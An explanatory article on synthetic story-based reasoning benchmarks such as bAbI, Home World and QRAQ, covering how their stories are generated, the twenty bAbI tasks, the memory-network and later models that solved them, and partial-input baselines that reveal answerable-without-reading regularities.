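# Story-based reasoning benchmarks from bAbI to Home World: what their scores do and do not show

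## What is a simulated story, and why test reasoning with one?

Story-based reasoning benchmarks are collections of short artificial texts that researchers use to test whether a computer system can follow a story. A small program simulates a few people and objects in a handful of rooms, turns each event into a sentence, and gives the system a problem about the result. Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced the best-known benchmark, bAbI, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). In the same year, a group at MIT built Home World, where the system moves about a simulated house and acts in it. A team that included IBM researchers introduced QRAQ in 2017. Its stories leave out who some of the people are, and the system can ask who they are.

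A typical item in the style of bAbI runs to four lines:

> Mary went to the kitchen.  
> Mary picked up the apple.  
> Mary went to the garden.  
> Where is the apple?

No sentence states that the apple is in the garden, so a reader has to infer it by combining the second and third lines. A simulated story is a text like this one, which a program writes from a sequence of events in a small artificial world.

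### Events, world state and sentences

The simulator does not begin with English. It begins with commands, such as "joe go playground" or "joe get football" in the example that Weston and colleagues give, and each command changes the world state, which is the simulator's record of where everyone and everything is and who holds what. Only then does a set of templates turn the command into a sentence. For Mary and the apple the layers line up like this:

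| Command | World state afterwards | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| mary go kitchen | Mary in the kitchen; apple in the kitchen, nobody holding it | Mary went to the kitchen. |
| mary get apple | Mary in the kitchen, holding the apple | Mary picked up the apple. |
| mary go garden | Mary in the garden, holding the apple | Mary went to the garden. |

The system under test sees only the right-hand column. The middle column also includes facts that the text has not yet revealed. For instance, the apple is in the kitchen from the start, but a reader can work that out only when Mary picks it up.

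The bAbI simulator also tracks the size and colour of objects, whether people are hungry or tired, and which places are next to each other. If the designers have written a rule for a character, such as that hungry people look for food, the character follows it. Otherwise the program picks a valid action at random, so nobody can pick up a thing that someone else is holding, drop a thing they do not have, or walk to a place that isn't connected to the one they are in. The templates vary the wording somewhat, so "get" may appear as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". The world is still very small, with four people, six places and three objects in a typical task and a total vocabulary of about 150 words.

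Because one program produces both the story and the world state, it can also compute the answer. It answers "Where is the apple?" by looking up the apple's location in its record. Researchers can generate as many questions as they like, each with an answer, without anyone having to read the stories and label them. Those answers can still be wrong or ambiguous. In *Reasoning in Vector Space*, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) solved nearly all of bAbI with hand-written rules and then examined the remaining errors. In the task about people handing objects to one another, they traced two errors on test questions to the answer key, which had used an old handover instead of the latest one. Another task describes two green lions and a yellow one, then asks for the colour of a lion called Brian. The key gives green, but a reader who goes by the most recent lion would answer yellow, and nothing in the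 text rules that out. The designer therefore still has to make sure that the text settles the answer.

Whoever controls the generator also controls the difficulty. A designer can lengthen the chain of supporting facts, which are the sentences a solver needs to answer the question. The apple question has two, the picking up and the walk to the garden. A designer can also add irrelevant sentences about other people, or put more of the story between the last mention of the apple and the question about it. A 2014 forerunner of bAbI, with four characters, three objects and five rooms, used this last method. According to the *Survey of reasoning using Neural networks* (2017), its designers set the difficulty by how many statements back the person or object in question could last have appeared, and neural networks did poorly because they could not retain sentences from too far back. Weston and colleagues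 point out that a designer can also make the task easier by reducing the varied wording to bare symbols, or by moving the supporting facts next to the question so that memory matters less and reasoning more. Such adjustments are hard to make one at a time in texts that people wrote for other purposes.

### Answering, acting and asking

The same kind of simulated world can be used for quite different tests. In bAbI, the system reads a complete story, then answers a question with one word or a short list. It cannot change the events or gather more information.

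In Home World, the system takes part in the story as the player. *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay, 2015) treats Home World as a text game, a simulated world in which the player reads descriptions and types commands such as "eat apple" or "go east". The player cannot see the game's true state, only a description of the current room and of the task. A misreading can therefore lead to a wrong move, and the player must continue from the resulting state.

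In QRAQ the story has gaps. Suppose that John was in the kitchen as well, and that the third line read "$v went to the garden", with $v standing for either John or Mary. The apple could then be in the kitchen or the garden, and careful reading would not settle which. At each turn, the system has to decide whether it already knows the answer and, if not, choose a variable whose value would narrow the possibilities, as Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger (2017) explain in *e-QRAQ*, an extension of the benchmark. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which uses ordinary factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 not, found that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

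### What the solver has to assume

The answer "garden" to the apple question depends on several assumptions that the story never states. People make them without noticing, but a system that starts with no background knowledge has to learn them.

In a simulated story, only what is written, or what follows from it, is true. A real Mary might have set the apple down on the kitchen table before she left, or handed it to someone at the door, but in the story neither happens unless a sentence describes it. Counting questions also depend on this assumption. One bAbI story that Lee and colleagues reproduce opens with Mary taking an apple, and two lines later the question is how many objects she is carrying. The correct answer is "one". A cautious human reader might prefer "at least one", since Mary could have had a book under her arm when the story began, but that would be marked wrong.

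Nothing changes unless an event changes it. Mary is still holding the apple in the third line because no line in between has her dropping it. Lee and colleagues state two resulting rules for objects: a carried object goes where the person carrying it goes, and a dropped object stays where it is until somebody picks it up. The second rule is often needed in longer stories, where Mary may drop a football in the garden and walk through three more rooms before the question comes.

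In these stories, different names belong to different people. If "Sandra" could be another name for Mary, then "Sandra went to the office" could mean that the apple Mary is carrying had moved too. Novels and news reports often refer to one person in several ways, such as Mrs Smith, the headmistress and Mary, within a page. Most bAbI tasks use one name per person, and any pronouns refer only to people in the previous sentence.

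A person can be in only one place at a time, so if Mary goes to the kitchen and later to the garden, she is no longer in the kitchen. The order of the sentences therefore determines where she is. A system that only tracks which words occur together would link "Mary" to both "kitchen" and "garden" and have no way to choose between them.

The benchmark also has smaller conventions. Answers to counting questions must be English words, not digits, and lists of objects must follow the order in which the person picked them up. These conventions are not general knowledge about the world and can be learned only from the worked examples that come with the benchmark.

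### Learning and scoring

Those worked examples are the training set, stories and questions with the answers supplied. In supervised learning, as Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues explain in their survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), the training procedure compares the model's decision with the known right answer and uses the error to adjust the model. Researchers then measure the model on a test set of items it has not seen. For each bAbI task, Weston and colleagues used 1,000 questions for training and another 1,000 for testing. They counted a task as passed at 95% correct, a threshold they call arbitrary.

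The test stories are new, but they come from the same generator with the same settings, so this is a same-distribution test. A good score rules out mere memorisation of the training items, but the model may still have relied on an exploitable regularity, a pattern in the data that lets it answer correctly without the intended reasoning, because any such pattern will be in both the training and test sets. For example, if a faulty generator left the apple in the garden in half of all stories, a model that always answered "garden" would score 50% on the test set without reading the stories.

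Researchers can help catch this by running a baseline, a deliberately simple method, on the same items for comparison. On the easiest bAbI task, which asks where a person is, a blind guess among six rooms would be right about one time in six. Weston and colleagues also ran a classifier that picks the most likely answer using short word sequences from every sentence that shares a word with the question, without regard to which sentence came last. It got 36%. A model that scores 40% on this task has therefore shown very little, because it does far better than guessing but only slightly better than the classifier.

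Home World doesn't give the correct action for each step, so a system learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, the environment returns rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In Home World, the player gets a reward for completing a task and a small penalty for every step, so the system has to learn which of its moves were useful.

### Why failure counts for more than success

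Weston and colleagues objected that the question sets of their day, which drew on school science exams and stories written for children, tested several abilities at once. To answer a single question, a system might have to work out who "she" is, make a deduction and know something about the world. When it got the question wrong, nobody could tell which of these it lacked. They borrowed the solution from software engineering, where programmers test each small part of a program separately before testing the whole. Each bAbI task was meant to check one skill in the simplest form possible, so that a system's result would "unequivocally provide feedback on its capabilities".

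Artificial stories also prevent a program from answering questions with knowledge it picked up from other texts. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, built reading questions from news articles by blanking out a name or term in a summary sentence. If a headline asks whether fish oils can help fight prostate [blank], any program that has counted words in enough newspapers will fill in "cancer" without reading the article. They had to replace every name with an arbitrary marker to make the article matter. In an artificial story about Mary and an apple, a program cannot learn from other texts where Mary went.

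The bAbI paper's central claim is that its tasks are prerequisites. If a system cannot answer the apple question after training, it probably cannot track objects through a sequence of events, and it will probably fail on real tasks that require this. But Weston and colleagues also write that a learner which solves all the tasks "is not necessarily close to full reasoning", and that a method which does well on them must still be shown to work on real data.

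This seems right about success. As the imaginary garden generator illustrates, there may be several ways to get the right answer, and only some of them would work on other texts. But it slightly overstates what failure shows. A system can also fail because it does not know the test's conventions, like the reader who answers "at least one", and that failure predicts nothing about how well the system would follow a real story. The training set is supposed to prevent this by teaching the conventions along with the skill, so the inference from failure is much stronger for a system that has trained on the task than for one that has not.

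Hermann and colleagues grant that generated stories supply almost unlimited data and let researchers isolate one phenomenon at a time. They object that many similar approaches never moved from synthetic data to real language, because a closed world lacks the complexity, richness and noise of real language. Later defenders of such tests have mostly accepted this and claimed less for them. *What's my model inside of?* (2024) presents its own synthetic tasks as "unit-tests" of comprehension, in which a poor result is a warning sign that a model may struggle with harder, more natural texts, and a good result still needs confirming on real data.

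Small simulated worlds are much older than these benchmarks. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks on a simulated table and answered typed questions about them. Text adventures such as *Colossal Cave Adventure* (1976) later let the public explore a world by typing commands, and the bAbI simulator copies that form. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, chose a tiny domain so that the program could have deep knowledge of it, but he warned that a program may succeed because its makers picked a problem that "some simple special-purpose solution" will solve.

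## How are the bAbI tasks built, and when were they solved?

bAbI's generator has only ten commands, which act in a world of people, objects and places. What it can produce determines whether bAbI has a special-purpose solution of the kind Winograd warned about. A person can go somewhere, get an object, get an object from another object, put one object in or on another, give an object to someone, or drop it. "Look", "inventory" and "examine" let a character inspect the world, and "set" changes a state, for example by making someone hungry. For each task, Weston and colleagues enable only the commands the task needs. Task 1 uses "go" alone, and task 2 adds "get" and "drop".

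The templates vary "drop" as they do "get", using "dropped", "left", "discarded" or "put down". In the pronoun tasks, "he" can replace "Daniel". The sentences are short, with almost no nesting. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) counted 177 different words in the version they used, in which stories had up to 320 sentences.

### One item from command to answer

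The table follows a task 2 story that Lee and colleagues reproduce from the training data, with the commands filled in. It omits lines 6 to 8, where John and Sandra move around and the same question is repeated.

| Line | Command | Text | Football in the world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mary go kitchen | Mary went to the kitchen. | in the kitchen |
| 2 | sandra go office | Sandra journeyed to the office. | in the kitchen |
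| 3 | mary get football | Mary got the football there. | with Mary, in the kitchen |
| 4 | mary go garden | Mary travelled to the garden. | with Mary, in the garden |
| 5 | where football? | Where is the football? | **garden** (facts 3 and 4) |
| 9 | mary drop football | Mary dropped the football. | in the garden |
| 10 | mary go kitchen | Mary journeyed to the kitchen. | in the garden |
| 11 | where football? | Where is the football? | **garden** (facts 9 and 4) |

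The answer stays the same throughout, but the reasoning needed to reach it changes. At line 5 a solver can find out who has the football and report where that person is. At line 11 the same method gives the wrong answer, "kitchen", because Mary has dropped the football. The solver needs to know where she was when she dropped it, so line 4 is still a supporting fact and the more recent line 10 is a distraction.

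The training file gives the answer to each question along with the line numbers of its supporting facts. A learner may use those numbers in training but does not get them at test time. Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in English shuffled into gibberish. A system should score about the same on all three versions unless it relies on outside knowledge of English.

### The twenty tasks

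Each task is a separate set of questions. The tasks are grouped below by what their questions ask, and the examples are adapted from the bAbI paper.

| What the question asks for | Tasks | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaining one, two or three facts | 1–3 | Sandra took the milk. Sandra went to the office. Sandra went to the hallway. Where was the milk before the hallway? | office |
| Word order | 4, 5 | The garden is north of the office. The office is north of the kitchen. What is the office north of? | kitchen |
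| Yes or no, counting, lists | 6–8 | Daniel took the milk. Daniel took the apple. Daniel left the milk. How many objects is Daniel holding? | one |
| Negation and uncertainty | 9, 10 | Bill is either in the park or the cinema. Is Bill in the park? | maybe |
| Pronouns and joint subjects | 11–13 | Mary and John went to the office. Then they moved to the garden. Where is John? | garden |
| Time expressions | 14 | This morning Julie went to the school. Yesterday Julie went to the park. Where was Julie before the school? | park |
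| Deduction and induction | 15, 16 | Cats are afraid of wolves. Winona is a cat. What is Winona afraid of? | wolves |
| Position and size | 17, 18 | The box fits inside the chest. The chest fits inside the suitcase. Does the suitcase fit in the box? | no |
| Path finding | 19 | The office is east of the hallway. The garden is north of the office. How do you go from the hallway to the garden? | east, north |
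| Motives | 20 | Yann is hungry. Where will Yann go? | kitchen |

The word-order tasks are meant to defeat systems that only look at which words are present. "What is north of the office?" and "What is the office north of?" contain the same words but have different answers. The motive task depends on rules that are missing from the stories. In the simulator, hungry people go to the kitchen and bored people go to the garden, and a learner has to pick up both habits from the training questions. The first habit matches common sense, but the second is specific to the simulator.

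Some tasks depend on others. For example, a system needs to handle yes/no questions (task 6) before it can handle negation (task 9). Weston and colleagues asked researchers to run one model on all twenty tasks without tuning it for each.

### How a memory network finds the supporting facts

The model that did best in the bAbI paper was an extended memory network, a type of neural network that Weston and two colleagues had introduced the year before. It stores every sentence of the story in its own slot. When a question arrives, it looks for the most relevant sentence, adds that sentence to the question, and looks again. Each such step is called a hop. The original version makes two:

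> first fact = the sentence m with the highest s(question, m)  
> second fact = the sentence m with the highest s(question + first fact, m)  
> answer = the word w with the highest s(question + both facts, w)

The function s measures how well two texts match. It treats each text as a bag of words (an unordered list of its words) and uses a learned table of numbers U to turn that list into a vector (a row of numbers). The score is the dot product of the two vectors, s(x, y) = (Ux) · (Uy), which is large when the vectors point in similar directions.

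For the question at line 5 of the football story, the best match on the first hop should be "Mary got the football there", since it mentions the football. The search text then includes Mary as well, so the second hop should find a sentence about where she went. Lines 1 and 4 both fit, and the words alone don't show which is right. The network therefore also receives features that indicate which of two sentences is older, and it can learn to prefer the later one. Finally, it ranks every word in the vocabulary, and "garden" should rank first.

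In the bAbI paper, the network learned these hops from training data that marked the supporting facts for every question. Here the first hop should return line 3 and the second line 4, and training adjusted U whenever another sentence scored higher. This is called strong supervision. Under weak supervision, the network gets the story, the question and the answer "garden", but must learn for itself which sentences matter. If it answers wrongly, the training data don't show whether it picked the wrong sentence or misread the right one.

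### The 2015 results

The table gives the main scores that Weston and colleagues reported after training on 1,000 questions per task.

| Method | Trained on | Mean accuracy | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier | answers | 34% | 0 |
| LSTM | answers | 49% | 0 |
| Original memory network | answers and supporting facts | 75% | 7 |
| Classifier with language-analysis tools | answers, supporting facts and other labelled text | 79% | 11 |
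| Extended memory network | answers and supporting facts | 93% | 16 |

An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text word by word and carries a running summary forward. Its overall score of 49% is inflated by tasks where guessing would get about half the answers right. On the yes/no questions about location, position and size, it scored between 48% and 52%.

Each extension behind the 93% fixed a specific weakness, which could be identified because each task tests one skill. The original network always made two hops, so it scored 20% on questions that need three facts. Letting it continue until it predicted a "stop" symbol raised that score to 100%. Replacing the bag of words with sequences of up to three words raised the score on the first word-order task from 69% to 100%.

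Weston and colleagues were surprised that their original network scored only 52% on the yes/no questions. The network's preference for "yes" over "no" is the sum of one part from the question and one part from the fact. Suppose the question asks either whether John is in the garden or whether he is in the office, and the fact puts him in one of the two. The sum has to be positive when the places match and negative when they don't. But the two matching cases together contain the same four parts as the two mismatched cases, so their totals are equal, and no amount of training can make one total positive and the other negative. A nonlinear matching function, which can respond to combinations of question and fact, raised the score to 100%.

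Four tasks still fell below the 95% pass mark: counting at 85%, lists at 91%, positional reasoning at 65% and path finding at 36%. Lists passed with 5,000 training questions and counting with 10,000. Positional reasoning and path finding still failed with more data, and Weston and colleagues thought these two tasks would need a general search procedure that memory networks lacked.

The number of tasks a model passes depends on the arbitrary pass mark. The extended network passed size reasoning with exactly 95%, and at a mark of 90% it would also have passed lists. The LSTM passed nothing, but it scored 94% on one of the pronoun tasks.

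The table also mixes the effect of the architecture with the effect of the labels, because the memory networks were trained with the supporting facts marked and the LSTM was not. Sukhbaatar and colleagues helped to separate the two by testing a memory network trained without the marked facts. It relied instead on a rule of thumb that the first supporting sentence should share a word with the question, and the second should share words with the first and with the answer. This network passed two tasks and had a mean error of 40.2%, compared with 6.7% for the extended network trained with marked facts. So a large part of the 2015 success came from the labels, which ordinary text does not have.

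### Learning from answers alone

The end-to-end memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues was the main attempt to do without those labels. A memory network that picks the single best sentence is hard to train from answers, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice as it was, and so gives the training procedure no direction to move in. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the choice with a blend. For a question vector u and sentence vectors mᵢ, each hop works like this:

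> pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ)  
> o = Σ pᵢcᵢ  
> next u = u + o

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and cᵢ is a second vector for the same sentence that holds what the network reads out. Because the weights vary smoothly, training can propagate an error in the answer back through all three hops and adjust the parameters in each.

In one task 2 story, John drops the milk, takes it again and moves to the hallway, while Sandra and Mary walk elsewhere. In the first hop, the trained network put 88% of its weight on the sentence where John takes the milk, and in the second it put all its weight there. In the third, it put all its weight on his move to the hallway. The dataset labels these two sentences as the supporting facts, but the network was never given those labels. Sukhbaatar and colleagues chose which stories to display, so this is evidence that the network can work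 in the intended way, but not of how often it does.

With 1,000 training questions per task, their best average error was 12.4%, from a version that passed 9 tasks. With 10,000 per task, a larger version reached 4.2% and passed 17. More data alone was not enough, since an LSTM trained on 10,000 questions per task still failed 16 tasks.

The larger network solved path finding, with 2.3% error, but got 51.8% of the induction questions wrong. A smaller version, without the added nonlinearity and with a different way of sharing learned values between hops, had 0.4% error on induction and 66.5% on path finding. Since these changes swapped one failure for the other, it's hard to tell from either result which kind of reasoning a three-hop memory network can do.

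### From 17 tasks to 20

Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) reported in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* that the recurrent entity network was the first model to pass all twenty tasks with 10,000 questions. An entity network reads each sentence once and updates a fixed set of memory slots, 20 in the bAbI experiments, whereas a memory network keeps the whole story and searches it after the question arrives. Each slot has a key, which can come to represent one person or object, and a content, which can hold that entity's current situation. A sentence changes a slot if it matches either the key or the content. For example, "Mary picked up the ball" should write Mary into the ball's slot. "Mary went to the garden" then matches that slot's content, so the ball's location can change even though the sentence doesn't mention the ball.

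To see what their model stored, Henaff and colleagues trained a version on task 2 with the keys fixed to particular words. After the model read one story, the slots for people and objects held their correct locations. The slots for rooms held nothing useful, probably because no question in that task asks who is in a room.

Henaff and colleagues' network had a mean error of 0.5% when trained on 10,000 questions. With 1,000 questions, its mean error was 29.6% and it passed only 5 tasks, worse than the older end-to-end network. Henaff and colleagues called the 1,000-question setting an open problem and noted that most recent work had moved to the 10,000-question setting. *Query-Reduction Networks for Question Answering* (2016) also reports weaker results with less data. Its model passed all twenty tasks with 10,000 questions, but the best version passed only 15 with 1,000.

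In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) tested the standard Transformer, the architecture that most language models use. It failed 10 of the 20 tasks even with 10,000 questions each, because it fit the training stories too closely. Their variant, the Universal Transformer, applies the same processing step repeatedly, and one version sets the number of steps separately for each position. That version passed all 20 tasks with 10,000 questions each and 17 with 1,000. It averaged 2.3 steps on stories that need one supporting fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three, though with a wide spread.

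Finally, *Self-Attentive Associative Memory* (Le, Tran and Venkatesh, 2020) describes a model with one memory store for items and another for the relationships between them. The relationship store uses outer products, which multiply every number in one vector by every number in another. This keeps a grid of values for each pair, where ordinary attention keeps a single weight. A single model trained on all twenty tasks together, with 10,000 questions each, averaged 0.39% error over ten runs. It passed every task in nine runs and failed path finding in the tenth, with 8.8% error.

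| Model | Training questions per task | Tasks passed | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network (2015) | 1,000 | 9 | 12.4% |
| | 10,000 | 17 | 4.2% |
| Recurrent entity network (2016) | 1,000 | 5 | 29.6% |
| | 10,000 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Universal Transformer, variable steps (2018) | 1,000 | 17 | 4.55% |
| | 10,000 | 20 | 0.21% |
| Self-attentive associative memory (2020) | 10,000 | 20 in nine of ten runs | 0.39% |

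These rows are not strictly comparable. *Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (2016) notes that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used version 1.1 of the dataset, whereas later papers used 1.2. Some models also learned each task separately while others learned all twenty at once, which can affect the results a lot. When the entity network learned them together, its best run still got 10.6% of the three-fact questions wrong, so it would not have passed all twenty.

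Most of the scores also come from the best of several runs, chosen by performance during training or on held-out training questions. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016), the strongest model had 2.9% error in its best run and 6.4% on average. Le and colleagues list the Universal Transformer's average error as 1.12% and its best as 0.21%. Their own model's 0.39% is an average, so it is a stronger result than it looks in the table.

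By 2018 the larger setting left little room for improvement. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) lists six earlier models that passed 18 or 19 tasks with joint training on 10,000 questions. It also found that about 6% of the induction items it examined allow more than one answer, like the question about Brian the lion, and that the answer key doesn't always follow the majority of the evidence. The entity network got only 0.2% of the induction questions wrong. Guessing between defensible answers should have produced more errors, so the network had presumably learned how the generator settles such cases.

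The scores also don't rule out that a model can answer some questions from part of the input, or show that it could handle new combinations of the tasks' parts. Researchers still use bAbI, sometimes in its original form and sometimes with its facts hidden inside long documents. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) tested a new memory design on the 10,000-question version, and the design failed one task in each of ten runs.

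### How little a solution needs

Lee and colleagues had come close to a perfect score before any of the learned models passed all twenty tasks, and without fitting their system to the answers. A standard language parser turned each sentence into a relation, which was easy in so small a vocabulary, and they designed the reasoning by hand. Every person, object and place gets a vector of length 1. For the football story, write f for the football, m for Mary and g for the garden. "Mary got the football" becomes the matrix fmᵀ, an outer product that binds the football to Mary, and "Mary travelled to the garden" becomes mgᵀ. Multiplying them gives

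> (fmᵀ)(mgᵀ) = f(mᵀm)gᵀ = fgᵀ

because mᵀm is 1 for a vector of length 1. The result has the same form as a stored fact, and it places the football in the garden.

The same multiplication works for many relations besides carrying. If Winona is a cat and cats are afraid of wolves, it links Winona to wolves. If the box fits inside the chest and the chest inside the suitcase, it links the box to the suitcase. Lee and colleagues found that most of the twenty tasks reduce to chains of one relation. Even in the first word-order task, which uses compass directions, no single example combines north–south with east–west. Only positional reasoning and path finding need several relations at once, and the extended memory network had failed both.

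For path finding, Lee and colleagues gave each direction its own matrix and made south the inverse of north, so that a step north and a step south cancel out. Positional reasoning needs matrices that have the same effect applied twice as once, since something to the left of a thing on the left is still on the left. With these matrices they scored 100% on eighteen tasks, 99.8% on three-argument relations and 99.5% on induction, where the shortfall came from the faulty and ambiguous items in the answer key.

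Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, developed a general theory that maps inference in predicate logic (the formal logic of objects and their relations) onto vector operations. The bAbI methods are a simplified case of this theory.

The learned results still have value. Weston and colleagues had said in advance that hand-coded solutions would miss the point, because the tasks test whether a system can discover the rules from examples. But if most of the tasks share one rule, passing them is much less than mastering that many separate skills. Lee and colleagues warned against judging a network's capacity by its bAbI scores alone.

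A second simple system supports the same conclusion. Searle and Bingham-Walker (2015), in *Dynamic Adaptive Network Intelligence*, stored each story as a graph of entities joined by labelled links and answered questions by following the links. Given the class of each word (name, item, place and so on), their system passed all twenty tasks with a mean error of 0.6%. A version without the word classes learned path finding from three stories, 18 sentences in all, and made no errors on the test. The end-to-end memory network got more than 80% of the same task wrong after 1,000 training questions. The graph system had a large advantage because storing the places as a map joined by directions nearly solves the task, while the neural network had to learn to use such a map.

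Later work tried to learn the kind of representation that Lee and colleagues had built by hand. The network in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products* (2018) learned only from its errors on the answers. According to Le and colleagues, it averaged 1.34% error over ten runs, with 10,000 training questions for each task.

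## How much of bAbI can be answered from part of the input?

A bAbI item consists of a story and a question, and a solver should need both. The story of Mary and the apple could be followed by a question about either one, and the question "Where is the apple?" contains nothing about where anyone went. Researchers can check whether the data really work this way with a partial-input baseline. They train a model on only the stories or only the questions, together with the right answers, and then test it on items with the same part missing. If a model that never sees the question still gets 60% of the location questions right, compared with 17% for blind guessing, many of the answers must be predictable from the stories alone.

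That 60% would be a minimum, since a better model might find more. A low score is weaker evidence, because the baseline may have missed a pattern and because some patterns need a little of both the story and the question. For example, the method that fails at the end of the football story reports where the last holder is now. It uses both parts, so hiding either one would not expose it.

### Kaushik and Lipton's test

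Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran partial-input baselines on bAbI and four other reading datasets. They corrupted the data without changing the model. For the story-only version, they kept each story with its answer but paired it with a random question. For the question-only version, they kept each question with its answer but randomised the story. The network therefore still received both a story and a question, but one of them contained no information about the answer.

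For bAbI they used a three-hop key-value memory network, a variant of the end-to-end memory network. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, and the last column is the full score minus the better of the two partial scores.

| Task | Full input | Story only | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, three-argument relations | 99 | 31 | 34 | 65 |
| 10, uncertainty | 98 | 47 | 44 | 51 |
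| 6, yes/no | 100 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| 1, one fact | 100 | 53 | 18 | 47 |
| 14, time expressions | 96 | 50 | 18 | 46 |
| 4, two-argument relations | 100 | 59 | 22 | 41 |
| 15, deduction | 100 | 64 | 34 | 36 |
| 9, negation | 99 | 63 | 64 | 35 |
| 12, joint subjects | 100 | 74 | 15 | 26 |
| 11, pronouns | 94 | 71 | 17 | 23 |
| 8, lists | 97 | 79 | 34 | 18 |
| 2, two facts | 100 | 86 | 17 | 14 |
| 7, counting | 94 | 85 | 48 | 9 |
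| 17, position | 57 | 48 | 48 | 9 |
| 19, path finding | 30 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| 18, size | 93 | 53 | 91 | 2 |
| 16, induction | 48 | 47 | 26 | 1 |
| 13, pronouns for two people | 94 | 94 | 18 | 0 |
| 20, motives | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 3, three facts | 39 | 60 | 22 | −21 |

Kaushik and Lipton report that the story-only model got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks, counting task 14, where its rounded score is 50%. Half is a crude threshold because guessing works better on some tasks than others. On task 6, where every answer is yes or no, the model's 48% is no better than guessing, but its 53% on task 1 is about three times the score expected from guessing among six rooms.

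The tasks at the top of the table are hard to answer from part of the input. On task 5, which asks who gave what to whom, a model given either part alone doesn't get much more than a third of the answers right. Accuracy on tasks 1, 4 and 6 also falls by at least 40 points without the full input.

Kaushik and Lipton also report that the story-only model matched the full one on tasks 3, 13, 16 and 20. This is a serious finding for tasks 13 and 20, since both models scored 94% on task 13 and 100% on task 20. It means little for tasks 3 and 16, because the full model scored only 39% and 48% and had not learned them, though earlier networks had. The differences on the position and path-finding tasks are small because the full model had not learned those either.

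On task 3, the model given the full input scored 21 points lower than the story-only model. It could have matched that model by ignoring the question, so the gap points to a failure of training, and smaller differences in the table may also be unreliable. The story-only model's 60% still counts against the task, because it is far above chance.

On task 2, the full model answered every question correctly, including the 14% that the story-only model missed, so it must have combined story and question on at least those. The story-only model's 86% therefore doesn't show that the task is mostly fake. On size reasoning, the full model recovered only 2 of the 9 points that the question-only model missed, which is very weak evidence that it compared any sizes in the story.

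### Older scores in a new light

A baseline whose input left out who the question was about did as well on task 13 as the LSTM, which scored 94%, so the LSTM's score doesn't show that it understood pronouns. RStudio's *Trains a two-branch recurrent network on the bAbI dataset*, a programming example, lists the LSTM's scores beside those of another simple recurrent network, which reached 90.8% on size reasoning, compared with the LSTM's 52%. That gain isn't good evidence of better reasoning, because a model given only the questions reached 91%.

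The scores on the negation task are suspicious too. The LSTM scored 64%, RStudio's network 64.0%, the question-only model 64% and the story-only model 63%. Most likely, one of the two answers makes up about 64% of the data and all four networks learned to give it.

Stories and questions that people wrote have the same problem. Kaushik and Lipton tested a dataset of excerpts from children's books, in which the model reads 20 sentences and fills in a blank in the next. When the missing word was a verb, a model given only the question scored 55.7%, against 52.5% for the same model given the story too. On the news questions in which Hermann and colleagues had replaced the names with markers, models given only part of the input scored 25.6% and 38.3%, against 77.8% for the model given all of it. The problem was smallest in SQuAD, a collection of questions about encyclopedia paragraphs, where a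 question-only model scored 4.0 out of 100 and the full model 79.1 on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words.

In SQuAD, too, a model needs the paragraph but rarely has to connect two parts of it, so a low score on partial input does not guarantee that a benchmark tests that skill. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) cites work which found that more than 90% of SQuAD questions can be answered from a single sentence of the paragraph.

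Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset, or a better score on one, also report how well models do when given only the question or only the passage. Otherwise, they argue, a new model design may appear to be better at matching questions to stories when it is only better at classifying stories. They suspect that researchers have little reason to report these scores, since leaving out unflattering results may make a dataset paper easier to publish.

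### How a generator leaves regularities behind

These regularities can arise without careless design, because every rule in the public generator is sensible and the regularities come from how the rules combine. According to its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, the generator also records what a reader could know after each line and uses this to choose fair questions. This code is a rewrite of the program that made the released data, though its developers report very similar scores with it.

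In task 20, which asks about motives, the simulated people follow a routine. Someone becomes tired, goes to the bedroom and picks up the pajamas, and the questions follow the same routine. In the released data, a story that ends with Antoine taking the pajamas comes with the question "Why did Antoine get the pajamas?", and the answer is "tired". If Jason picks up a football in the last line, the question is why he did so, and the answer is "bored". If Yann is thirsty in the last line, the question is where he will go. If this pattern holds throughout, the last line determines both the question and the answer, which would explain the story-only score of 100%. It also explains why questions alone score as high as 70%, since pajamas go with tiredness in every story.

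The stories in task 2 reveal their questions less directly. The program can ask about an object only if the text reveals where it is. In one story from the released data, John grabs an apple and later leaves it, but no sentence places John in any room. Mary puts down some milk in the garden, so the program can ask only about the milk. Of six task 2 stories sampled from the data, four leave just one possible object, so a model could identify it without seeing the question. Six stories are too few to show that this explains all of the 86%, but they show how a story can reveal its question.

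In the size reasoning task, some objects keep the same relative sizes from story to story and others don't, judging by four stories from the released data. The stories use six objects: a chocolate, a box of chocolates, a suitcase, a chest, a container and a box. The box is bigger than the container in two of the stories and fits inside it in a third. But no story contradicts the chocolate being the smallest object and the box of chocolates the second smallest. Judging by these stories, the answer to "Does the box fit in the chocolate?" is therefore "no" whatever the story says.

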